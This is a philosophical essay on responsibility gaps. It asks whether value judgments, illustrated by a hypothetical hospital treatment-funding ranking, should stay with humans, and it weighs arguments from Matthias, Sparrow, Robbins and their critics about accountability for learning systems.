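# Responsibility gaps as a reason to keep value judgments with humans

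## What a responsibility gap is, and what counts as a value judgment

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a harm or wrong seems to call for holding someone responsible, but no one meets the conditions for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Philosophers have since applied it to autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and medical software, and also to companies and committees that involve no machines. Some of them argue that people should keep making judgments about what is good, fair or deserved, because a machine cannot answer for such judgments. Critics reply that the people and institutions behind the machine can answer for them, that the gap does little harm, or that machines may one day be able to answer for their own judgments.

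In a hypothetical case, a hospital authority has a limited budget, and for years a three-member panel decided which treatments it would fund. The authority now follows a ranking from a learning system, which engineers trained on the panel's past decisions and on surveys of public preferences. It funds treatments from the top of the list until the money runs out. A woman with a rare disease learns that her treatment ranked too low to be funded for anyone with the disease. She writes to ask the authority who decided this and why.

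In England, a set of health service regulations, *The National Health Service Commissioning Board and Clinical Commissioning Groups* (2012), already requires a body that refuses a patient's request for a treatment it does not generally fund to give that patient its reasons in writing. Researchers have also aggregated people's preferences into automated systems for allocating donor kidneys. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reviews that work and notes that individual answers were diverse and unstable.

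### What the patient might be asking for

She may want reasons, and a chance to object to them. A person is answerable for a decision when others may rightly ask for the reasons behind it and are owed a reply. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), which deals with scholarly interpretations made with generative AI, lists three requirements for this: the judgment must be attributable to someone, the reasons must be statable, and counterexamples must be able to change the judgment. The last requirement matters a good deal to the patient, because a letter explaining the refusal gives her little beyond an explanation if the office that sent it could not revise the decision whatever she wrote back.

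Or she may think that somebody did wrong and deserves blame, which is the more serious charge of culpability. Panel members who explained a refusal and turned out to be right would be answerable for it but not culpable. If she wants money, her question is about liability, a legal duty to pay or be penalised that can exist without any fault.

Because the authority spends public money, it must also account for its conduct to people other than her. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of public accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a legislature or a court. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Finally, she may care less about her own refusal than about the next one, and want to know whose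 job it is to prevent it. Unlike blame, that duty concerns future conduct.

Being responsible for the refusal is different from causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch with no reason to expect that it will set off an explosion. The person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it.

A person who causes a harm is usually culpable for it only if two conditions are met. Both appear in Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The control condition is that the action must originate in the agent, without outside compulsion. The knowledge condition is that the agent must be aware of what he or she is doing or bringing about. Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses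 whether a person must know that the conduct is wrong, or need only believe in the facts that make it wrong, or need only be capable of noticing those facts. The choice matters in the funding case, where a manager who never thought to ask how the system ranks rare diseases did not know about the harm but could have found out in an afternoon.

Some philosophers, such as George Sher and Angela Smith, would drop the control condition. Attributionists, as they are called, hold people responsible for conduct that reflects their own evaluative judgments or moral personality, even if they lacked control over it. On that view, "I could not control the machine" is not an excuse by itself. But the outcome must still reflect somebody's judgment, and in the case of the ranking it is hard to say whose.

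*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility there should be, according to robust intuitions, and how much leading theories can assign to anyone. A harm that is nobody's fault is often just bad luck, not a gap. In Da Silva's example, a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution. The owner may want someone to blame, but all sides agree that it would be unreasonable to expect to find anyone. Because a gap is a difference between two amounts, it can be partial. Several people may each bear some responsibility, and the total may still be less than intuitions call for.

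Da Silva also reports a stricter definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap occurs if and only if a merely minimal agent (something that acts without being a moral agent) does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would be responsible. The funding case meets the last condition unusually well, because until recently the treatments were refused by three people, and a patient could write to them.

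### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), began by explaining why responsibility for ordinary machines is seldom hard to assign. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has that control. It specifies what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict the machine's behavior and accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible because the flaw lies in the machine's construction. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is solely to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault.

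Matthias granted that under this scheme, sometimes no one is responsible. For example, if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, no one is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. He worried that such cases would stop being rare because society was coming to depend on learning machines, which by design fall outside the scheme.

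Matthias illustrates this with an office tower whose elevators learn from the building's traffic and adjust themselves to shorten waiting times. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and a large sum of money is lost as a result. The operator gave no command that caused this. The manufacturer can say that the elevators had changed their own parameters since delivery, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented what they did that day. Matthias did not think it would help even to have a mathematical proof that the algorithm converges on the shortest overall wait. Even if 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, he wrote, that is no guarantee against error, so it does not establish who is responsible for this one.

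Better engineering could not remove the errors either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly. Its designer must permit mistakes to have a working product at all. The maker has lost control of the system without the operator gaining it, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

In a footnote about a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, Matthias rejected the idea of closing the gap by having a person check each output. Hospitals would use the program where no experienced pathologist is available, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Other systems work too fast for a person to check, such as a computer that controls sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor building. *No One to Blame*, a 2026 study that draws on interviews with AI practitioners, calls this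 mismatch between a system and the person checking it "synchronic overload", and includes cases where the expertise needed to contest a decision is missing.

Matthias did not conclude from this that people should keep such decisions for themselves. He thought it unrealistic to do without learning machines, because simple, verifiable programs cannot handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and most citizens would not accept leaving those tasks undone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read him as posing a dilemma in which society must give up either learning machines or human responsibility for them, and they call his position "fatalism". That label fits his abstract, where he says that traditional concepts cannot bridge the gap, but it fits his last paragraph less well, because there he calls for a way to deal with the gap in moral practice and legislation.

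Matthias himself pointed out a weakness in the argument. He conceded that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning of the dangers, but he set this aside as a different point. However, selling a machine or putting it to use is an act that someone controls, and much of the later debate is about how much responsibility can be based on that act.

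The funding case also fits Matthias's argument less neatly than the elevator case does. Nobody could have known about the half-hour wait before it happened, but the authority can read a ranking of treatments before refusing anyone and see that the patient's disease is near the bottom. It therefore has more control over the outcome than the elevator's owner had, and a weaker excuse for a bad result. But it may not be able to see why the disease ranks so low, because, as Matthias said of neural networks in general, people can test how such a system behaves but cannot look up what it has learned.

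### Four gaps

That difference is easier to handle if "responsibility gap" covers several problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it covers at least four, with different causes, and that Matthias described only one of them.

He described the culpability gap. AI adds more parties to a decision and makes the result harder to foresee, so each party may have a legitimate excuse. Suppose the ranking is unfair to people with rare diseases. The engineers trained the system competently. The authority tested it on ordinary cases, where it did well. The old panel members, whose decisions became training data, were thinking about other patients, and the members of the public who took the survey answered questions about health in general. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning. They say the gap matters because people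 who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to take care, victims are less likely to get compensation, and resentment has no proper target, which may make people look for a scapegoat.

The moral accountability gap concerns people's ability to explain their conduct to one another in everyday life. People often ask each other why they did something (why were you late, why did you turn down that job?), mostly without wishing to blame, and being able to answer is part of understanding one's own conduct. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program loses some of that ability. In the funding case, so does the official who signs the refusal letter. She can tell the patient that the treatment ranked too low, but not why. She also understands her own part in the decision less well than a panel member understood theirs.

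A public accountability gap opens when discretion moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms and are not questioned in any public forum. In a book on automated welfare systems in the United States, Virginia Eubanks found contractors that could not or would not disclose why their systems had failed. The hospital authority would have this gap if a legislative committee asked its director how the ranking weighs rare diseases against common ones, and the director had to refer the committee to a supplier that treats the method as a trade secret.

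The active responsibility gap can exist before anything goes wrong. It arises when people who design or use a system do not realize that preventing harm is their job, or realize it but lack the skill or will to do that job. The engineers may believe that they only need to reproduce the panel's decisions accurately and that fairness is the authority's job. The authority's managers may assume that the engineers have handled it. In that case, nobody checks how the ranking treats small groups of patients.

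The list has become a standard reference. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing systems made up of many AI agents, cites it as the refinement of Matthias's observation. The proposal addresses two of the four gaps, culpability and public accountability, by producing records that let an auditor trace what caused a bad outcome. Da Silva objects to treating the four as one family because they have different causes and need different remedies. A rule requiring explainable AI, for example, might improve public accountability without narrowing the culpability gap. The objection seems right about remedies. If the hospital authority published every line of code and every training example, the committee would be better off, but the patient might still have no one to blame. These differences also make the list useful, because someone who claims to have closed the responsibility gap may have closed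 only one of the four.

### Describing and evaluating

The authority's system could instead have estimated how many months each treatment adds to a patient's life, what it costs and how many people will need it next year. Those are descriptive outputs, which report or forecast facts. A ranking by priority is an evaluative output, or value judgment, meaning a verdict on what is good, fair, deserved or more important.

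Many ordinary words both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call these thick terms, and examples include "cruel", "generous" and "selfish". Thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate and say little else. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* observes, to call an act selfish may be to call it bad, but not every bad act is selfish. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, uses these distinctions to sort machine outputs and would leave every evaluative one, thick or thin, to people.

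Oregon ran into the distinction when it tried to rank treatments by formula. The Oregon Health Authority's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, describes the attempt. The state legislature created a Health Services Commission in 1989 to list health services in order of importance. The commission gathered estimates of effectiveness from hundreds of specialists, collected data on costs, and surveyed 1,001 residents on how badly various conditions affect health. It then computed a ratio of cost to benefit for each pairing of a condition with a treatment. Every commissioner disagreed with the resulting list, which ranked cheap and very effective treatments for minor complaints, such as teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking, above moderately effective treatments for very serious illnesses. The commissioners concluded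 that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. They replaced the formula with broad categories that they ranked by importance, and afterwards moved individual items "by hand".

Oregon's later formulas still contained value judgments, and anyone who looked could find them. In the method that the commission completed in 2006, maternity and newborn care carries a weight of 100 and treatment of nonfatal conditions a weight of 20. A condition can score up to ten points for the healthy years it takes away and up to five for the suffering it causes. The commissioners decided, rather than measured, that healthy years can count for twice as much as suffering. An Oregonian who disagrees knows which number to dispute and whom to write to. The hospital authority's system must contain something equivalent to those weights, but spread across parameters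 that no one chose individually.

A system trained on the panel's decisions forecasts what the panel would have decided. This forecast is descriptive, and one could test it by reconvening the panel. It takes on the role of a value judgment when the authority stops asking the panel and follows the forecast instead. From then on, the ranking predicts a judgment that nobody makes. The survey data do not supply that judgment, because the public has no settled verdict for a system to report. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes disagreement and hesitation as pervasive in studies of kidney allocation, even under controlled conditions.

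Matthias's argument does not depend on whether a system's output is a value judgment. His cancer program gives a descriptive output, since the cells in the image are either cancerous or not, and he found the same gap there as in the elevator. If control is all that matters, a learning system that measures is as troubling as one that judges, and the gap is no special reason to keep value judgments with people. A special reason would have to come from something else, most likely answerability. The philosopher David Shoemaker, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that when we ask people to answer for what they did, we are responding to their evaluative judgments. A patient who doubts a measurement can ask for another test, but if she doubts that her disease matters less than other people's, she is questioning a judgment that perhaps nobody made. The case for human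 judgment depends on whether delegating a value judgment opens a gap that delegating a measurement does not.

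## The case that people must keep value judgments because machines cannot answer for them

The best-known version of the case comes from a page of a 1979 IBM training course: "a computer can never be held accountable", and therefore a computer "must never make a management decision". IBM still quotes the line, which opens *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on the company's website. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image of the page to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it lost the original page in a flood two years later, and IBM's archivist searched the corporate collection several times without finding a copy.

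The line is incomplete as an argument because it gives no reason why only someone accountable should make management decisions, and it leaves open which decisions those are. Nobody minds that a payroll program works out everyone's tax each month. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, judges decisions by how much is at stake, and ranks lending decisions low because the worst result is that a borrower defaults. But that is the worst result for the lender, and an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses may see the stakes differently. Philosophers have since tried to supply a reason for requiring somebody to answer for decisions and a principled way to tell which decisions require it.

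### Why someone must answer for a killing

This argument comes from the ethics of war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. The machine does not malfunction; it identifies the soldiers correctly and attacks them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when a machine does it.

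The programmers have a good defense unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and, like the makers of Matthias's elevators, they do not control what it learns. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Armed forces prefer to blame the commanding officer, as with artillery, where whoever orders the shelling accepts the risk that some shells will miss. Sparrow accepts that model for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its targets, the officer's order did not determine who would die, and the more the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to punish the officer. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could punish the machine itself, because punishment requires suffering that other people could pity or regret having caused.

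This matters to Sparrow because he thinks an army can fight justly only if someone accepts responsibility for each death, or others could rightly assign it to someone. He says an army that ignores this condition treats its enemies "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The condition also has a practical basis, because a court cannot try a war crime if no one can identify the criminal. Sparrow accepts that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame. His condition rules out a weapon only if its nature typically leaves nobody responsible, which is also part of his objection to anti-personnel mines.

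Sparrow's argument does not depend on how accurate the weapons are. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make their own choices in battle but cannot answer for them. He observes that a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the problem of responsibility would remain. By the same reasoning, a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do could still fail his test. The argument can therefore still apply as the technology improves, but it seems to put having someone who can answer for deaths ahead of other people's lives.

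The argument also depends on machines that are too autonomous for anyone else to answer for, but not developed enough to answer for themselves. Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 fit this description; he regarded them as comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Others doubt that any machine could fit it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to settle the blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. Sparrow later objected to autonomous weapons on different grounds, arguing that they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to him, argues that they do not differ in this way from weapons armies already accept.

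If the patient in the funding case dies because she did not get her treatment, her family will want the two things that Sparrow says a dead soldier's relatives deserve. But his condition is about killing, and it would apply equally to a machine that only measured things, if people died as a result. So it gives no reason to treat value judgments as special.

### "Loitering" and "suspicious"

Robbins bases the boundary on what the machine outputs. Image-classification software can describe a picture, reporting that it shows a man and a black bag indoors. It can also label the man "dangerous" or "suspicious", which are thick terms, or "bad", which is a thin one. He might be labeled "suspicious" because he is alone in a ski mask, hanging about and biting his fingernails, but the label counts against him whatever its basis. If residents of a white neighborhood keep calling the police about a "suspicious"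 person, he will probably have to deal with the police, and he will learn that people who look like him are unwelcome there. If they called only because he is black, they have harmed him without justification, and Robbins thinks they should have to account for it.

He would let the software report that the man is alone and loitering, and leave it to a person to decide whether that makes him suspicious. In a 2021 interview with Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, he explained that the software's makers can define loitering as wandering around within a two-meter area for more than two minutes. Anyone can then check whether the man did so, but there is no such check for whether he was suspicious.

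People can check a machine's measurement without knowing how the machine reached it, a difference from judging that Matthias's cancer program did not bring out. Robbins (2021), in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, does not object to opacity as such. He approves of a program that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest and outputs only "true" or "false". How it reaches that output hardly matters, because people can find out whether the patient's heart had stopped. At worst, the program misses an arrest, which leaves the caller no worse off than without it. When a machine judges that someone is suspicious, people have no such fact to check. They can only examine the reasons for the verdict, and an opaque machine does not reveal them.

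### Four grounds for the restriction

In *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), Robbins gives four reasons why machines should not make value judgments: people cannot test how well machines make them, machines lack the moral agency required to make them, machines that made them could change people's values, and current AI cannot give the reasons that would justify its judgments.

Testing a moral machine is hard because people disagree about what a correct verdict would be. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of attempts to build such machines, contrasts them with thermostats, which can be tested against objective, measurable criteria. For a moral machine, it is unclear even how to choose a standard. The survey adds that the practical importance of this problem is easy to exaggerate, since designers can confine a machine to one domain and test it against that domain's requirements.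 Reconvening the hospital authority's old panel would test only whether the system imitates the panel, not whether the panel was right. Wide agreement with the panel would not show that it was right either, since, as the survey notes, much of the world considered slavery acceptable until a century and a half ago.

But nobody ever measured the panel's efficacy. If untestable verdicts are unacceptable, the verdicts of the three panel members were already unacceptable long before the machine was introduced. Robbins needs another reason to trust the panel members, and the natural one is that they could explain their decisions.

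The argument from moral agency also needs another premise. Even if no one can blame a machine or demand that it defend itself, the same is true of a hammer, and carpenters still answer for what they do with hammers. To get from the machine's lack of agency to a ban on evaluative outputs, Robbins must also show that no person can answer for those outputs as a carpenter answers for the use of a hammer.

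Robbins's worry about changing values draws on recommendation systems. According to *Recommending Ourselves to Death* (2023), CASSIS's notice of a book chapter by Robbins, YouTube modified its algorithm expressly to expand viewers' tastes, and what viewers then watch feeds back into later recommendations. The funding case has a similar loop. After five years, the authority's recent decisions will all have followed the ranking. If engineers retrain the system on those decisions, it will learn from its own earlier output as though the panel had endorsed it, and by then officials may find it normal that rare diseases come last. Price lists, court rulings and textbooks also change what people value, but this change would be objectionable because nobody ever gave a reason for it.

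So each of these three grounds depends on the fourth, which concerns reasons. Robbins holds that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it. Two guards might both call the same man suspicious, one because of his ski mask and the other because of his skin color, and only the second would have done him an injustice. Even the engineers who built the funding system could not say whether its evaluations rested on fair or unfair considerations. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist quoted in Willison (2025), similarly argues that a judge who must ground a decision in law cannot base it on an approximation of earlier cases that the judge does not know. She would rather give the judge a system that retrieves specific, well-documented cases. The authority's system instead provides an approximation of the panel's earlier cases.

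Language models already write justifications on request, and these are often plausible, but they need not contain the considerations that produced the output. Robbins argues in his thesis that even a true explanation would not help. He reasons that if an autonomous weapon explained why it killed a suspect, a person would still have to judge whether the reasons were acceptable, and anyone who already knows which reasons are acceptable could write them into an ordinary automated procedure and do without machine learning. But people often recognize a good reason that they would never have thought to write down in advance. A panel member might see at once that a lack of alternatives for patients counts in a treatment's favor, without having listed this beforehand. If people can judge explanations this way, the fourth ground depends on a limitation of today's systems, and better methods of explanation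 would weaken it.

Only two of the four grounds, moral agency and justifying considerations, are about responsibility. The first affects whether anyone could blame the machine, and the second affects whether anyone could answer for its verdict. The worries about testing and about changing values would remain even if a minister regularly defended every line of the ranking in parliament.

### Relying on a claim that no one makes

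Even if the official who signs the patient's letter trusts the ranking completely, she is passing on a claim that she did not arrive at and cannot support, namely that this disease matters less than others. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that an output like this ranking gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until a person takes responsibility for it.

The argument starts from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker. Someone who asserts that an object is made wholly of copper must accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is made of aluminum, and be ready to defend the claim if others ask. The speaker must also be ready to act on the claim. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but is not about to grab a favorite toy and run, has not grasped what the words mean.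 If assertion is an action for which the speaker is responsible, and machines cannot be responsible for actions, then machines cannot assert anything. Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" at red things. The squawk may be perfectly reliable, and a listener can infer from it, as from an instrument, that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not testified to anything.

Sparrow and Flenady remark that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are colored but cannot stop when a light turns red, and that no one could hold it responsible if it failed to stop. The claim about stopping is dated, since driverless cars do stop at red lights, but their argument rests on the claim about responsibility. Some philosophers would also reject their starting point. Sparrow and Flenady mention Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue in a book that the outputs of AI have meaning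 of their own.

People rely on machines, and according to Sparrow and Flenady they can do so because somebody has vouched for the machines. A designer, manufacturer or regulator takes responsibility for the claim that the outputs are good enough to act on, and everyone else relies on that person. If someone challenges an output, the person who vouched for the machine cannot simply reply that the output came from it. Following John McDowell, Sparrow and Flenady call that reply an exculpation, which excuses the speaker for believing something but gives no reason to think it true. Limiting the machine to advice does not help either. They write that a system that only lists targets is no less troubling if soldiers then routinely attack those targets. The authority works down its own list in much the same way.

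They concede that someone who vouches for a machine need not always explain how it works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has watched it over time and found it reliable. This is sensible, but it helps measurements far more than value judgments. An engineer can vouch for the cardiac arrest program because doctors find out which patients had one. Watching a priority ranking for ten years would not show that the diseases at the top really were more important. Anyone who vouches for the ranking must either give reasons for its verdicts or vouch for something else, such as its agreement with the old panel.

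Sparrow and Flenady come close to this contrast when they discuss predictive policing. Experts may testify that the software works reliably, but the police need a different kind of justification to act on its predictions by arresting members of an over-policed minority. Together with Robbins's point about testing, this concession best explains so far why delegating a value judgment might open a responsibility gap that delegating a measurement does not.

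Answering for a decision may involve more than giving reasons. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares diagnosing cancer with sentencing a criminal. The patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether it comes from a doctor or a program. A defendant who faces a robot judge seems to lose something even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's. Tasioulas identifies the loss as reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law. He also doubts that a machine's reasoning, even if courts could make it transparent, would provide reasons for imprisonment that the defendant could understand. He adds that such machines have no share in human solidarity and cannot account for their decisions as a human judge can.

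Tasioulas makes this argument tentatively, partly by asking how it would feel to live in such a world. Answerability is only one part of the argument, and reciprocity might favor human judges even if machines could answer for their decisions. The funding decision falls somewhere between his two cases. Like the cancer patient, the woman with the rare disease mainly wants to live, and a ranking that saves more lives has an obvious appeal. But the refusal also resembles a criminal sentence, because a public body is telling her, in the name of her fellow citizens, that other people's claims come first.

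### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers' points make an argument that goes well beyond the IBM line:

1. Whoever refuses a person something important on the strength of a value judgment owes that person an answer. The answer must give the considerations behind the judgment, and it must come from someone who can defend the judgment or change it.
2. Only an agent who reached the judgment for reasons, or who has weighed the reasons and adopted it, can give such an answer.
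3. Learning systems are not agents of that sort.
4. When people simply follow a learning system's value judgment, no person reached it. No person can adopt it on its merits either, because nobody has access to the considerations behind it and no test of accuracy can stand in for them.
5. So nobody can give the answer.
6. It is wrong to adopt a way of making decisions that typically leaves such answers ungiven, if there is a workable alternative.
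7. Therefore people should make these value judgments themselves and use learning systems for descriptive work.

The first premise draws on Sparrow's discussion of the relatives of the dead, the second and third on Sparrow and Flenady, and the fourth on Robbins. The sixth includes the word "typically" because Sparrow allows for accidents.

In the funding case, the authority owes the patient an explanation of her disease's ranking. The official can tell her that the system reproduces the panel's decisions very well, which is a reason to use the system but doesn't explain why her disease ranks below another. If she replies that the ranking ignores the lack of any other treatment, the official cannot tell whether she is right. Under the restriction, the system would supply only estimates of benefit, cost and demand, and a panel would do the ranking. The panel might be slower and less consistent,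 but a member could read the patient's letter and change their mind about the ranking.

The argument allows plenty of automation. Oregon's commissioners chose their weights, so a computer that applied the formula would be carrying out a judgment that identifiable people had made and could defend. The argument also allows an official to read the machine's ranking, weigh the matter herself and agree. She can answer for the result because she made the judgment and treated the ranking as a suggestion. It does not allow her to accept the ranking first and think up reasons afterwards, because the patient would then be arguing against reasons that played no part in the decision.

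The fourth premise is the most open to objection. The authority's director chose the system, knew it was opaque and could switch it off, and some philosophers think that is enough to make the director answerable for the system's verdicts.

### Whether the line can hold

The conclusion assumes that people can tell descriptive work from evaluative work, but language makes this difficult. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) borrows the term "descriptive masquerade" for thick concepts that pass as plain description. "Obesity", for example, sounds clinical but carries judgments about discipline and worth. The paper also describes a manager who asks a language model which applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" might refer to productivity or to how well someone works with a team, and the model uses one reading without showing that there was a choice. Some recruiting tools invite employers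 to ask for "top talent" or a "strong culture fit" and return a list of scores.

"Loitering", Robbins's example of a neutral word, carries some disapproval, and people waiting for a friend seldom use it of themselves. Somebody also decided that two minutes was the limit, and that cameras should look for people standing still rather than people in distress. The estimates in the funding case raise the same difficulty. Months of life are easy enough to count, but the authority will also want to know about health, which *Making Intelligence* (2022) classes as a thick concept. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that removing the evaluation from such concepts and leaving the machine with the rest assumes the two components can be separated, which philosophers still dispute.

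Values also enter through the design of systems whose outputs look purely factual. The cardiac arrest program needs a threshold for answering "true". Lowering it catches more cardiac arrests but sends more ambulances to people who do not need them, and data cannot settle how many unnecessary trips are worth making to save one life. The choice of what to predict matters as much. Tasioulas criticizes Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein for treating bail decisions as essentially forecasts of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, because this sidelines the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the accused's dependents. Values also enter through the labels a system learns from. Robbins told Delta about an Amazon hiring system that learned from a workforce in which men held the management positions, and then favored men.

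Robbins's defenders would do better to read the restriction as forbidding only verdicts whose evaluative content came out of training without anyone choosing it. A machine could then apply values that people have chosen and stated, whereas nobody could follow a restriction that kept all values out of machines. One of Robbins's complaints in 2020 was that people would lose control over what descriptive content grounds an evaluation, and a published threshold does not take that control away. Someone set it at two minutes, can say why, and can change it to five if travelers object. The restriction would still forbid the funding system's ranking, but it would allow Oregon's formula.

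That reading suits narrow systems, whose makers can list every possible output in advance, but it suits general-purpose language models badly. A model that summarizes a patient's file may describe her as "frail" or "difficult", and no one can approve every such word beforehand. Formosa and Ryan, replying to an earlier paper by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Robbins, think machines in rich social settings will inevitably need moral skills. Robbins accepts that his argument is restrictive, and writes in his thesis that if it is sound, artificial general intelligence is a "non-starter". He could make it less restrictive by returning to a narrower claim in the thesis, that only evaluative outputs with morally significant consequences require explanation. A film recommendation would then be acceptable, but a word like "difficult" in a medical file might not be.

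Factual outputs can also settle a decision almost by themselves. Sparrow describes a display for fighter pilots on which a computer marks each approaching object as friend or foe. The marking is descriptive, but a pilot with seconds to act can do little except follow it. Defenders of the restriction can reply that somebody could test the display beforehand and vouch for it, which nobody can do for a ranking of diseases. They can say the same of the two-minute threshold, because the person who set it knew what rule she was adopting. But she never saw the people it would flag. If she can answer for what happens to them, it is harder to explain why the hospital authority's director cannot answer for the patients turned away because of the ranking.

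## The reply that designers, deployers and institutions can answer

Many writers think the hospital authority's director can answer to the patient, and that people who find nobody responsible for a machine's decision have not looked hard enough. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) takes this view of military AI and attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology.

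### Handing over a task

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons do not act independently. They work for people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop them, so he treats person and machine as a team in which the person is in charge and answers for what they do together. Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a task keep all the responsibility they had for it. He also doubts that delegating means losing control. According to van de Poel and Sand's *Responsibility beyond Control*, he points out that people use autonomous technologies to gain control. The hospital authority, for example, may have bought its system because the panel kept giving different answers to similar requests.

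Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reach a similar position through an argument about rights in *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2024). They argue that nothing should be free to act unless it can recognize the same freedom in others and take the blame for violating their rights. Machines fail that test, but a user can lend a machine the user's own right to act. The machine then acts on the user's behalf, so the user is the natural person to ask about what it does.

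Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think that Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers counts against his claim that the commanding officer cannot answer for what the weapons do. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and armed them. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him were responsible for the people those children killed. The children were almost old enough to answer for themselves, but this did not excuse the adults who armed them. Simpson and Müller call it negligence to give people tools they are not competent to use, as when someone lets a learner drive alone. They accept that there can be a responsibility gap when a child does something terrible that the parents could not have foreseen. But an officer who launches a weapon, unlike those parents, has sent it to do a job.

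This reply works best while the machine is incompetent. When a learner passes her driving test, she becomes responsible for her own driving, and nobody is negligent in lending her a car. When a machine passes its tests, its owners are likewise not negligent in using it, but the machine does not become responsible in their place. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

### Harm that is nobody's fault

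Simpson and Müller accept that consequence and compare such weapons to a bridge. An engineer builds a bridge to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that law or morality requires, such as lasting a hundred years and carrying vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton truck brings it down, the driver is to blame, and if there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. An autonomous weapon could likewise kill a civilian without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap and think morality can permit it.

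But an army may not set the tolerance level wherever it likes. Its weapons must put the other side's civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. Reducing the total number of deaths is not enough. Simpson and Müller take an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, by cutting the risk to 1 in 19 million for most people but raising it to 1 in 100,000 for a million of them. Simpson and Müller reject the second policy because nobody could justify it to that million. The authority's ranking might similarly lengthen lives across the region as a whole but leave people with rare diseases worse off than they were under the panel, and nobody could tell this from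 the totals.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, harm caused by a machine is either blameless, like the collapse of the bridge in the rain, or indirectly the fault of the people who designed, built or regulated the machine. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but he could have controlled it earlier by not getting in. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the earlier fault may be someone else's, as when a saboteur cuts the brakes. They also reject the worry that companies could use a gap to escape blame. If the hospital authority's director had bought an opaque system to hide behind it, the director would be to blame for any resulting harm.

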